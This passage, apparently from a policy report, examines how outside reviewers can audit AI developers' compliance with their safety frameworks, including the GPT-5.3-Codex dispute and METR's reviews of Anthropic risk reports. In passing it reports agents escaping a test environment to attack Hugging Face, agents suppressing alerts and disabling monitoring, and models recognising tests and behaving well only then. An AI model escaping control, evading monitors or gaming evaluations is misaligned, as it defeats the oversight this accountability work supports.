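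Reviews can take place whenever the company likes, at fixed intervals, or after events such as a planned release or a serious incident. If the company chooses the timing, it can pick a period when it will look good. If the dates are fixed, staff may follow the framework more carefully for just a few weeks around each review. Reviews tied to events happen when the risk is greatest, but they can delay a release, which companies are likely to resist.

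Homewood and colleagues combine the options into three packages:

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four and evaluation firm | Big Four and experts in several fields |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | A few controls for key commitments | A full set of controls |
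| Disclosure | Acknowledge the review | Publish the overall result; give key stakeholders a summary privately | Publish a summary; give key stakeholders details privately |
| If non-compliant | No delay | Hold back some actions until a few key areas are fixed | The same, with more key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

They think that leading companies could manage either of the first two packages in a first review. Companies can also mix the packages, within limits. For example, an evaluation firm can do little with only organisation charts, and an assessor can't test detailed controls using only board minutes.

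The minimalist package would give outsiders almost no assurance, though it might help a company prepare for a better assessment. An accounting firm would read high-level documents, apply vague criteria and perhaps report a result that the company would not have to publish. The middle package is the least that outsiders should accept, because it is the first to include a public result and evidence from the people who do the work.

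### From a vague commitment to an auditable requirement

An auditable requirement is a commitment rewritten to specify what evidence would show whether the developer met it. Homewood and colleagues describe a method in which the developer states an objective for each commitment, then identifies or designs controls to achieve it and puts them into practice. The reviewer tests a random set of controls for each objective and records any deviations.

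In their example, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release. It has five controls, including two named employees who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of the threat model, and a meeting after each release. The reviewer marks each control as implemented or not.

Asking whether a company reviews its threat model every quarter is much better than asking whether its safety case is "accurate", but a company could hold all four reviews in a year and learn nothing from them. A stricter requirement would have a named employee compare the threat model with new test results and incidents each quarter, record any change in a signed memo, and send it to the risk officer within ten days. The reviewer would ask for the four dated memos and the emails they were sent in. To catch memos that are on time but empty, the reviewer would also pick a known incident and check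 whether the next memo dealt with it.

The company, or a firm it hires, writes the controls, so the company could turn a strong promise into weak controls and pass easily. The reviewer should therefore compare the controls with the published framework before testing anything. Publishing the list of controls, with sensitive details removed, would also let outsiders make this comparison.

Commitments worded with "may" cannot be translated into testable requirements. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such clauses with conditions that would trigger a consultation. Until the company does so, a reviewer should record "no testable requirement" instead of "compliant", because otherwise the vaguest frameworks will get the best results.

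A maturity rating suits activities that are hard to judge with a yes or no. The usual scale has five levels, and companies often aim for the third. If a company has promised to forecast when its models will reach capability thresholds, level 1 means it does little or no forecasting. At level 2 it repeats a documented process, for instance every quarter, and at level 3 it consistently follows a fully defined process and uses the forecasts in management decisions. At level 4 it also records its forecasters' accuracy, and at level 5 its forecasts are consistently as good as those of the best human forecasters.

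Maturity ratings help a company improve, but they describe its usual practice, and a company with an excellent process may still have skipped it for an important release. The ratings also take considerable resources to design, and Homewood and colleagues think they probably go beyond what a compliance review needs, since compliance requires only one level. An assessor could reasonably use controls for promises tied to a release and maturity ratings for continuing work such as forecasting.

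### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against the model causing harm on its own initiative, rather than a user misusing it.

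The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed within days that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute as a possible first test of SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The Midas Project interpreted High cybersecurity capability as enough to require the safeguards.

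OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the report published with the model, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant High capability "in conjunction with" such autonomy.

Those three words do appear in the framework's table of thresholds, but in the column that describes the risk. The neighbouring column, which lists the required safeguards, has no condition about autonomy. It does restrict the requirement to large-scale internal deployment, so the drafters evidently put conditions in that column when they wanted them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. An earlier forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*,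 had described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This is mild evidence of how readers understood the text before anyone had a stake in its interpretation.

OpenAI's reading has some basis, however. The framework requires safeguards to reduce the risk associated with a capability, and the relevant risk is that a model escapes OpenAI's controls, which requires some autonomy. A second table in the framework, on long-range autonomy, calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High capability in any tracked category. This could mean either that only autonomous models need the report or that every model with High capability does. If it means the latter, OpenAI's earlier models with High biological capability would have needed one too.

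The Midas Project seems to have the better reading of the clause, but the choice between readings may matter less than it appears. In Appendix C.2, OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims that can show that misalignment risk is under control, so good evidence that the model lacked autonomy would have satisfied even the stricter reading. OpenAI needed the same evidence on its own reading, to know whether the rule applied. The readings differ in whether OpenAI had to show that the model was safe before using it widely, as the Midas Project holds, or had to do nothing until autonomy appeared.

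There was little evidence on autonomy. OpenAI said it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy on these proxies, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

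Other results in the system card are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI took to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage cyber operations. Apollo Research found few signs of covert deception but strong sabotage abilities. It warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, which is the kind of argument OpenAI made about autonomy.

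OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. One way to qualify as High is to automate cyberattacks end to end against reasonably hardened targets, which comes close to the framework's definition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it could not rule out this kind of automation either. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, the safeguards would have been required on either reading.

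An assessor with access to the company could settle most of this:

| Point at issue | Public evidence | Would support the Midas Project | Would support OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the clause | The 2025 text; OpenAI's explanation from February 2026 | Drafts or staff guidance from 2025 that apply the rule to every model with High cyber capability | Drafts or guidance from 2025 that also require long-range autonomy |
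| Scale of internal deployment | OpenAI monitored internal Codex use; no figures on users or tasks | Logs of widespread use before adequate safeguards were in place | Logs that show only small, restricted trials |
| Long-range autonomy | Proxy tests and mixed cyber results | Records of long attacks without human help; experts who disagreed with the official view | A suitable test, with a pass mark set beforehand, on which the model fell well short |
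| Safeguards against misalignment | Monitoring that reviewed activity afterwards | No safeguards report on misalignment before deployment | A dated report, with test results, that the Safety Advisory Group had accepted |

The existing monitoring would probably not have been enough for an adequate safeguards report. OpenAI acknowledged that monitoring after the fact does not prevent harm in the way such a report would require. This makes the company's defence depend heavily on the autonomy condition, but it doesn't prove a breach, because the report could have relied on other safeguards.

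To prevent a repeat, an assessor could turn the clause into four requirements. The numbers in the first are only suggestions:

1. Before more than 100 employees or 1,000 automated agents use a model, the Safety Advisory Group records whether it has High cyber capability or whether the company is treating it as if it does.
2. If so, the group accepts a dated report before wider use begins, with a test and a pass mark for each safeguard against misalignment.
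3. If the company relies on a lack of autonomy, the report includes a test of autonomy that staff chose before seeing the results. Without a valid test, the company treats the model as autonomous.
4. Logs show that the safeguards operated throughout the deployment.

From public documents alone, an outsider can establish the clause's wording, which version was in force, when OpenAI released the model, how it classified the model and what it disclosed about its tests and monitoring. This is enough to conclude that OpenAI has not publicly demonstrated compliance on the stricter reading, but not that it lacked the safeguards, because the public card only summarises the company's internal work on them. Establishing whether OpenAI had them would require deployment logs, internal reports and the minutes of the Safety Advisory Group. An assessor could interview staff about what the drafters intended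 and whether anyone objected, but staff now know which answer would help their employer, so documents from 2025 should count for more.

### What became of the complaint

In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There is no known ruling on the complaint.

The Midas Project made further allegations in September. *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, published by the Romanian outlet Capital, reported that OpenAI had adopted a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, under which it would assign each new model a risk level from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project said the company had published no such levels for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI disputes the claim, saying that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis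 of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices meet regulatory requirements.

Public documents are more useful here because anyone can check whether a system card contains the levels. But the documents can't show whether OpenAI assigned levels internally and kept them private. An assessor would need to find out whether the May framework requires OpenAI to publish the levels or only to assign them, and what it requires when a category such as loss of control has no direct equivalent in the older framework.

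Meanwhile, the Attorney General opened a formal investigation into a separate matter, the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) says the subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI created a public nuisance and made deceptive promises about safety. It is not established whether the suit also covers GPT-5.3-Codex or SB 53, so it can't be taken as confirmation of the February complaint.

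California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that internal records are hard to obtain, even by subpoena. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, in The Vanguard USA, quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested this allegation, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. A voluntary reviewer has no subpoena power, so it should get the company to agree to provide specific records before the work begins.

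### The reviews that Anthropic and G42 promised

Homewood and colleagues name Anthropic and G42 as two companies that had committed to commissioning compliance reviews by May 2025. It is not established whether either company's review took place or what either published about one. This isn't evidence that they broke their promises, because a company can commission a confidential review and disclose nothing, which Homewood and colleagues treat as a legitimate option.

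G42's promise is easier to check because it includes a schedule. When it announced its framework in February 2025, G42 said it would conduct internal governance audits, undergo annual external reviews "to ensure compliance", and publish a transparency report. On an ordinary reading, the first external review was due by February 2026. However, G42 promised only that the transparency report would share "key safety insights and risk assessments", so it could keep its word without publishing the reviewer's findings. METR and SaferAI both helped shape the framework, so neither would be an ideal reviewer of G42's compliance with it.

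The external review of risk reports in Anthropic's current policy differs from a compliance review, because a reviewer could find a risk report convincing without checking whether the company kept its other commitments. An assessor should ask both companies who did the review, which version of the framework and what period it covered, what records the reviewer saw, and what the company changed as a result. Even a company that wants to keep the findings private could answer the first two questions.

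### How a review can mislead

When a commitment is ambiguous, it would be better for a reviewer to report a result for each plausible reading than to pick the one the client prefers. In the Codex case, the result might be "not demonstrated" on the Midas Project's reading and "cannot determine" on OpenAI's, because there is no valid test. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. Reviewers could adopt the same rule as a default, since the developer chose the words and could have made them clearer. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee* (2025) offers a method for finding such problems earlier, by comparing what a framework permits with what the developer claims it does.

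Staff may also withhold information. According to Homewood and colleagues, they may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, worry about confidentiality agreements, or stand to gain from a release that raises the company's value. Lawyers may worry too, because a record that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could help prove negligence. The paper suggests anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and clear instructions about what staff may share. It also suggests bonuses for compliance and penalties for non-compliance, but these could easily give staff another reason to hide a lapse.

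A reviewer can also look for gaps in the records. OpenAI promises to track and investigate reports of possible violations of its framework, so the reviewer could ask for the log of those reports. If it contained nothing about misalignment safeguards from early 2026, when outsiders were publicly arguing about them, that would suggest that staff don't use the reporting system or don't trust it.

A clean result doesn't prove that a developer is safe, because a reviewer who checks only a sample can miss lapses. Suppose a company must get a second person's approval for every change to its monitoring, but skipped this for 20 of 200 changes. A reviewer who checks 10 changes at random has about a one in three chance of finding no lapse. Checking 30 reduces this to about 3%. Sampling suits routine controls like this one, but a company makes only a few release decisions a year, so the reviewer should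 check all of them.

A control can also be in place and still fail. In a later statement about Astra, OpenAI said it had put monitoring on all the model's agentic uses, including training and evaluation, and that alerts trigger a response to interrupt high-risk activity. As described, this is a clear improvement on February's monitoring. But according to the state's complaint, as reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in early October that internally deployed agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It isn't clear whether those agents ran on Astra, but in either case a reviewer who asked only whether monitoring was in place would have marked it as implemented.

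A clean result also goes out of date quickly. A review completed in January 2026 would have come before GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 and Astra, and under the annual schedule in both of the stronger packages, the next review would have come after all three. Annual reviews should therefore be supplemented by a short check before each major release, limited to whether the company has met the conditions its framework sets for that release.

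Finally, a developer may rewrite a rule after breaking it. OpenAI published its interpretation of the disputed clause on the day it released the model, and said it would make the clause more explicit in future versions of the framework. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI should have clarified the rule first. An adequacy review should judge whether the new rule is sensible, which it might be, since a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to escape control. A compliance review should apply the text in force when the company made its decision, and accept a later clarification only if records from before the dispute show that staff already understood the rule that way.

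## Reviewing the evidence behind a developer's risk claims

A developer can follow its framework exactly and still be wrong about how much risk its models pose. An outside reviewer of its risk report therefore has to check whether the evidence is complete, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether together they support the conclusion that the risk is acceptable. The answers can differ, as in the best-documented case so far, where METR agreed with Anthropic that a risk was very low but found that Anthropic had not shown it.

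The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight numbered claims to argue that misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) pose little risk. Some of these depend on further claims. For example, the third claim, that the models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment in all settings, depends on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, how Anthropic trained these particular models, and alignment test results.

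This structure helps a reviewer check whether several claims share a weakness. Suppose three lines of evidence each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all three mislead is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. But if all three rely on tests, and there is a 5% chance that the model recognises tests and behaves well only during them, the chance that all three mislead is at least 5%. Anthropic lists this kind of test awareness among the limitations of its August report.

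The August report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude may catch mistakes, but its review is no substitute for an outsider's. Anthropic warns in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that very advanced models might manipulate the evidence in a risk assessment.

### The rules in Anthropic's policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced the external-review rules and dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic describes external review as an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures for it exist. It promises a full review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the report's conclusions.

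Under version 3.0, a model is highly capable if Anthropic determines that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. This is a high bar. In a later version, Anthropic gives the example of a year when computing grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9).

Both conditions leave gaps. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and that may be the conclusion that most needs checking. If it wrongly decides that a model falls short, it has no duty to have the report reviewed. The condition on redactions covers only information that Anthropic wrote into the report and then removed, so it doesn't cover important evidence that the report never mentioned.

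Version 3.2, from April 2026, partly closes the first gap by giving new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its board. The trust can now request an external review of all or part of a risk report, whether or not the two conditions hold. It also receives regular briefings and must approve the reviewers, whereas Anthropic previously only had to consult it about them. However, a review that the trust requests may be private. Both thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* pointed out that the trust had not requested a review of the August report.

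Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead and have reasons to be candid. They shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company.

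Under the full procedure, Anthropic sends reviewers the risk report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and removes only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. It asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report, so the comments could arrive about five weeks after their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

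The reviewers comment on whether the information is adequate, whether the reasoning is rigorous, where they disagree, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also judge the redactions, including whether any are material to their disagreements. They may not disclose confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

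Since version 3.4, Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers, as long as every section has at least one reviewer. This makes sense for a report that covers both biological weapons and automated research, which few organisations understand equally well. But somebody should assess the overall conclusion, since a weakness may lie in how the sections fit together.

### The February claim about automated research

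Anthropic argued in the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that AI capable of doing research on its own could advance fields such as weapons or AI faster than anyone can manage the dangers. METR assessed the argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models.

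Anthropic argued first that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, and second that this was enough to consider the risk from automated research in every field low for the time being. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests could no longer support the first claim, because its models were already scoring close to the maximum. Anthropic had acknowledged in February that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

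Anthropic's assessment of whether Opus 4.6 met the threshold relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR rated each of its objections as minor, significant or critical:

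| Objection | METR's rating | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gave no argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields | Significant | Compare AI with human experts in several fields |
| The lowest possible answer was "<50% chance" | Significant | Let staff give any percentage |
| Staff may judge AI's effect on their work badly | Significant | Track measures such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending |
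| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant | Assess the pace of progress as well |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant; original review only | Report non-answers separately |
| Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk | Minor | Follow up with everyone, or with a random sample |
| The wording may have encouraged low answers | Minor | Use neutral wording |
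| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Survey more staff and describe their experience with the model |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" when it described the survey question | Minor; original review only | Restore it |

METR considered the small sample of 16 employees a minor problem. More respondents would not have fixed the answer options, which put a 1% chance and a 45% chance in the same category. Even if Anthropic had surveyed 1,000 people, it could not have distinguished a very low risk from one close to 50%. METR suggested adding an option below 1%.

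The follow-ups may also have introduced bias. Five of the 16 initially gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But some of the other 11 may have misunderstood the question in the opposite direction, and Anthropic had no comparable check for this. Correcting mistakes in only one direction skews the result the other way, even if everyone acts honestly. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, and these gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure.

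One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Even if so, their answer to the original question is still missing. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. The difference is small, but METR learned of it only through private correspondence, and readers of the public report could not have found it.

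Anthropic also told the employees that the survey, titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", was a main input to deciding whether the model fell under ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards. It put the crucial question in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see", so a respondent could easily have guessed which answer the company expected.

The objection about speed was the most important. Suppose that carrying out research takes 80% of a project's time and choosing a direction takes 20%. If AI carries out the research ten times faster and humans still choose the direction, the project takes 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28 of the original time. Research becomes about 3.6 times faster without full automation, provided that nothing else, such as computing power, holds it back. Anthropic's threshold covers models that "dramatically accelerate" research as well as those that automate it. The February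 report summarised some monitoring of the pace of progress, but its main claim addressed only full automation.

METR (2026) nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 suggested that the risk was very low, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field.

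METR did not rate any of its objections as critical because it reserved that label for problems that made it disagree with the conclusion, and the outside evidence had already persuaded it to agree. Without that evidence, METR said, it would have asked for much more information and might have called some of the problems critical. A reader who saw only the ratings would therefore think Anthropic's argument was stronger than METR found it.

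The evidence from months of public use also came too late to justify Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4.6 in February. A reviewer in April could reasonably use that evidence to judge the risk in April, but it is little help in judging whether Anthropic had good grounds for its decision at the time.

### How long the review took and what changed

The official review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a private document with further evidence. METR also had the survey questions, an internal review of the report, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster progress, and it could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff on Slack. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. It delivered two final versions of the review on 27 April, 52 days after the start.

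METR's original review assessed the report as it stood. The revised version assumed that Anthropic would correct the description of the missing answer and add the word "modest", so METR removed those two objections and raised its rating for the adequacy of the information. It is unclear whether Anthropic made either correction. METR recommends reading the original, which is sensible because the revised version mentions the error only in a footnote and an appendix.

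METR also did not examine the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacked the expertise to investigate whether AI research is an early warning for those fields. It did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave so much evidence out of the public report, because that evidence was missing entirely rather than redacted.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. The written policy would have given METR more freedom, but its procedure apparently didn't apply, since Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold and the review was voluntary.

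### Earlier and later reviews

METR had previously reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on sabotage, meaning harm that a model causes by acting against its developer's intentions. In October 2025, METR examined a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It read redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic also showed the redacted passages to an internal team, and asked both that team and METR whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). METR considered them justified on balance and agreed that the risk was low.

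In March 2026, METR again saw an unredacted report, this time on Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version of 11 February, and a companion review covers a revised version of 3 March. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", although it thought several supporting claims were weak. It was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Publishing a separate review of each version lets readers see which problems the developer fixed only after the reviewer had found them. This is an improvement on the pilot, in which Anthropic and METR both revised their documents several times.

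METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews but made specific criticisms each time. In both 2026 reviews, it relied partly on what had happened after release, which is evidence that a reviewer of an unreleased model would not have.

The next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was much lighter and relied only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic again had a veto but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's publication review.

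METR had far more evidence for its review of the August report's section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". According to The Next Web, Anthropic had written in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

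The gap in Anthropic's policy may already have mattered. The early warning threshold is probably the one that makes an external review compulsory, and Anthropic seems to have placed its models below it. If so, Anthropic had no duty to commission the review that questioned that placement. The public learned of METR's doubts because Anthropic had volunteered for a deeper assessment.

METR published that assessment on the same day as its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it analysed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI was responsible for much of the increase. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives an uncertainty range of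 roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Because this range extends well below and well above a doubling, it is difficult to reach a firm verdict on the threshold. The same post quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further than the organisation and said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his reply.

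In the spring, METR objected that AI might speed up research long before it could fully automate it, and by autumn METR was reporting something close to this. By McCandlish's account of METR's findings, AI still could not make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If Anthropic had kept asking only whether a model could replace a researcher, it could have continued to answer "no" while its research accelerated.

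Outsiders still can't check METR's estimate properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, particularly since faster progress is the danger in question. But the redactions leave the central estimate largely dependent on METR's judgement, so a second reviewer with the same access would be valuable.

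More reviewers may become available. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic named SecureBio and Accenture alongside METR and said it was in early discussions with several others. It is unclear whether SecureBio or Accenture has published a review of a risk report.

There is also no known public review of another developer's risk report comparable to METR's work on Anthropic. The closest substitute is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed the danger itself instead of judging a developer's argument. This approach doesn't rely on a developer to choose the right question, and the report covers four companies. But it doesn't show whether each company's own reasoning is good, which matters because the companies use that reasoning to decide what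 to release.

### When documents are enough

Reviewers can find faults in a developer's argument by reading documents, if the developer provides the right ones. METR needed the survey questions and an account of the follow-ups to see that an answer was missing and that "<50%" was too broad, but it didn't need to run a model. It could find the gap between full automation and faster research from the report's claims alone.

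Documents are much less useful for repairing a weak argument. The invented biological-weapons trial from the first section had too few volunteers to rule out a doubling of the success rate. A reviewer could find that problem with a calculator, but only a larger trial would fix it. With 100 people in each group instead of 40 and the same success rates (30% and 25%), the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates would run from about 0.8 to 1.9, which just excludes a doubling.

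New model evaluations are needed when the conclusion depends on what a model cannot do and the existing tests have become too easy. They are also needed when the developer has changed the model or its safeguards since testing, or when the model may have recognised that it was being tested. In its March review, METR thought such recognition might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, and recommended investigating it more deeply. Repeating the same tests would not have helped, because the model could have recognised them again.

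A reviewer may already have suitable results. In its April review, METR used its earlier estimates of the length of software tasks that Opus 4.6 could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. A reviewer without such results would have had to run new tests or withhold agreement.

For some claims, neither documents nor model tests are enough. Testing one model can't show whether a company's progress has doubled in speed. That requires records over time, including results from unreleased models. The thezvi post argues that someone looking only at the public models could still claim that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The lack of public reports, which reassured METR in April, would be poor evidence here, because the acceleration takes place inside the company.

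### A checklist for reviewers

The checks below follow from METR's reviews, mainly its review of the February report. A reviewer should send the requests at the start, because METR took almost three weeks to produce its first list of disagreements even with a cooperative developer.

| Check | What to request | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does the claim match the threshold? | The exact claim, the models and date it covers, and the current threshold | The developer rules out only the most extreme case |
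| Which evidence matters most? | A list of all the evidence, ranked by its effect on the conclusion | Staff opinion has replaced tests that became too easy |
| Are the numbers complete? | Counts of people invited, answers, non-answers and changed answers | "Nobody said yes", with no count of missing answers |
| Could the questions produce a different result? | Original questions, instructions and answer options | The lowest option includes a risk that would be unacceptable |
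| Did the developer check all results equally? | Records of every follow-up, repeated test and exclusion | It checked only the results that implied more risk |
| Do the claims share a weakness? | The assumptions behind each claim and each proxy | One failure, such as a model recognising tests, would undermine several claims |
| What did the developer leave out? | Relevant internal data that does not appear in the report, and the reasons for each redaction | The public report has few redactions but little evidence |
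| Was the evidence available in time? | Dates of the tests, the release decision and any later evidence | The case for release depends on experience after release |
| Do new tests need to be run? | Test methods, raw results, and changes to the model and safeguards since testing | The reviewer would agree only because no contrary evidence exists |
| What did the developer correct? | Dated copies of the report before and after the review | The review assesses corrections that nobody has confirmed |

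The reviewer should then publish two verdicts, one based only on the developer's evidence and one based on everything the reviewer knows. For the February report, the first would have been "not shown" and the second "very low risk".

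## Agreeing access, confidentiality and publication

METR found that a survey answer was missing from Anthropic's February risk report because Anthropic had shared the survey, and readers learned about it because Anthropic chose not to use its veto over METR's review. A less cooperative developer could have withheld the survey or used the veto. Before they start, assessors should agree in writing with the developer on what they will see and what they may publish. Once the work is under way, they have little bargaining power because the developer can stop answering their questions.

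### The terms to settle first

| Term | What to agree | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The exact claims or commitments, the models and dates covered, and a right to widen the work if something serious turns up | The assessor answers a narrow question and readers take it for a general verdict |
| Documents | A list of named records, including raw results and earlier drafts, with a delivery date | The developer hands over summaries |
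| Systems | The model versions, safeguards, logs and code the assessor may inspect or test | The assessor tests a version that nobody uses |
| Staff | Whom the assessor may interview, whether in private, and how the company will protect those who speak | The assessor meets only the people who made the decision |
| Duration | Start and end dates, with an extension if records arrive late | Time runs out while the assessor waits |
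| Security | Where the assessor reads each type of material, on whose devices, and who investigates a leak | The developer withholds material after work has begun |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance, and a right to disclose and dispute each removal | The developer uses secrecy to soften a finding |
| Comment | A fixed period for the developer to correct errors and add a reply; the assessor decides what to change | Rounds of editing alter the emphasis |
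| Publication | A right to publish any result by a set date, and to explain publicly if the work ends early | Only good news appears |

If developers can block publication, readers can infer less from every report, including the favourable ones. Suppose assessors complete ten reviews, three of them unfavourable, and developers block two of those three. Readers then see one unfavourable report out of eight, or about 13%, when the true share is 30%. Announcing each review when it starts would help, since outsiders could ask about a report that never came out.

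Readers also need to know how much the redactions matter. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. It is also useful to mark the conclusions that depend on evidence the public can't see, as METR does in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

At present each developer negotiates its own contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, partly so that a company can't shop around for the most accommodating auditor.

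### Four levels of assurance

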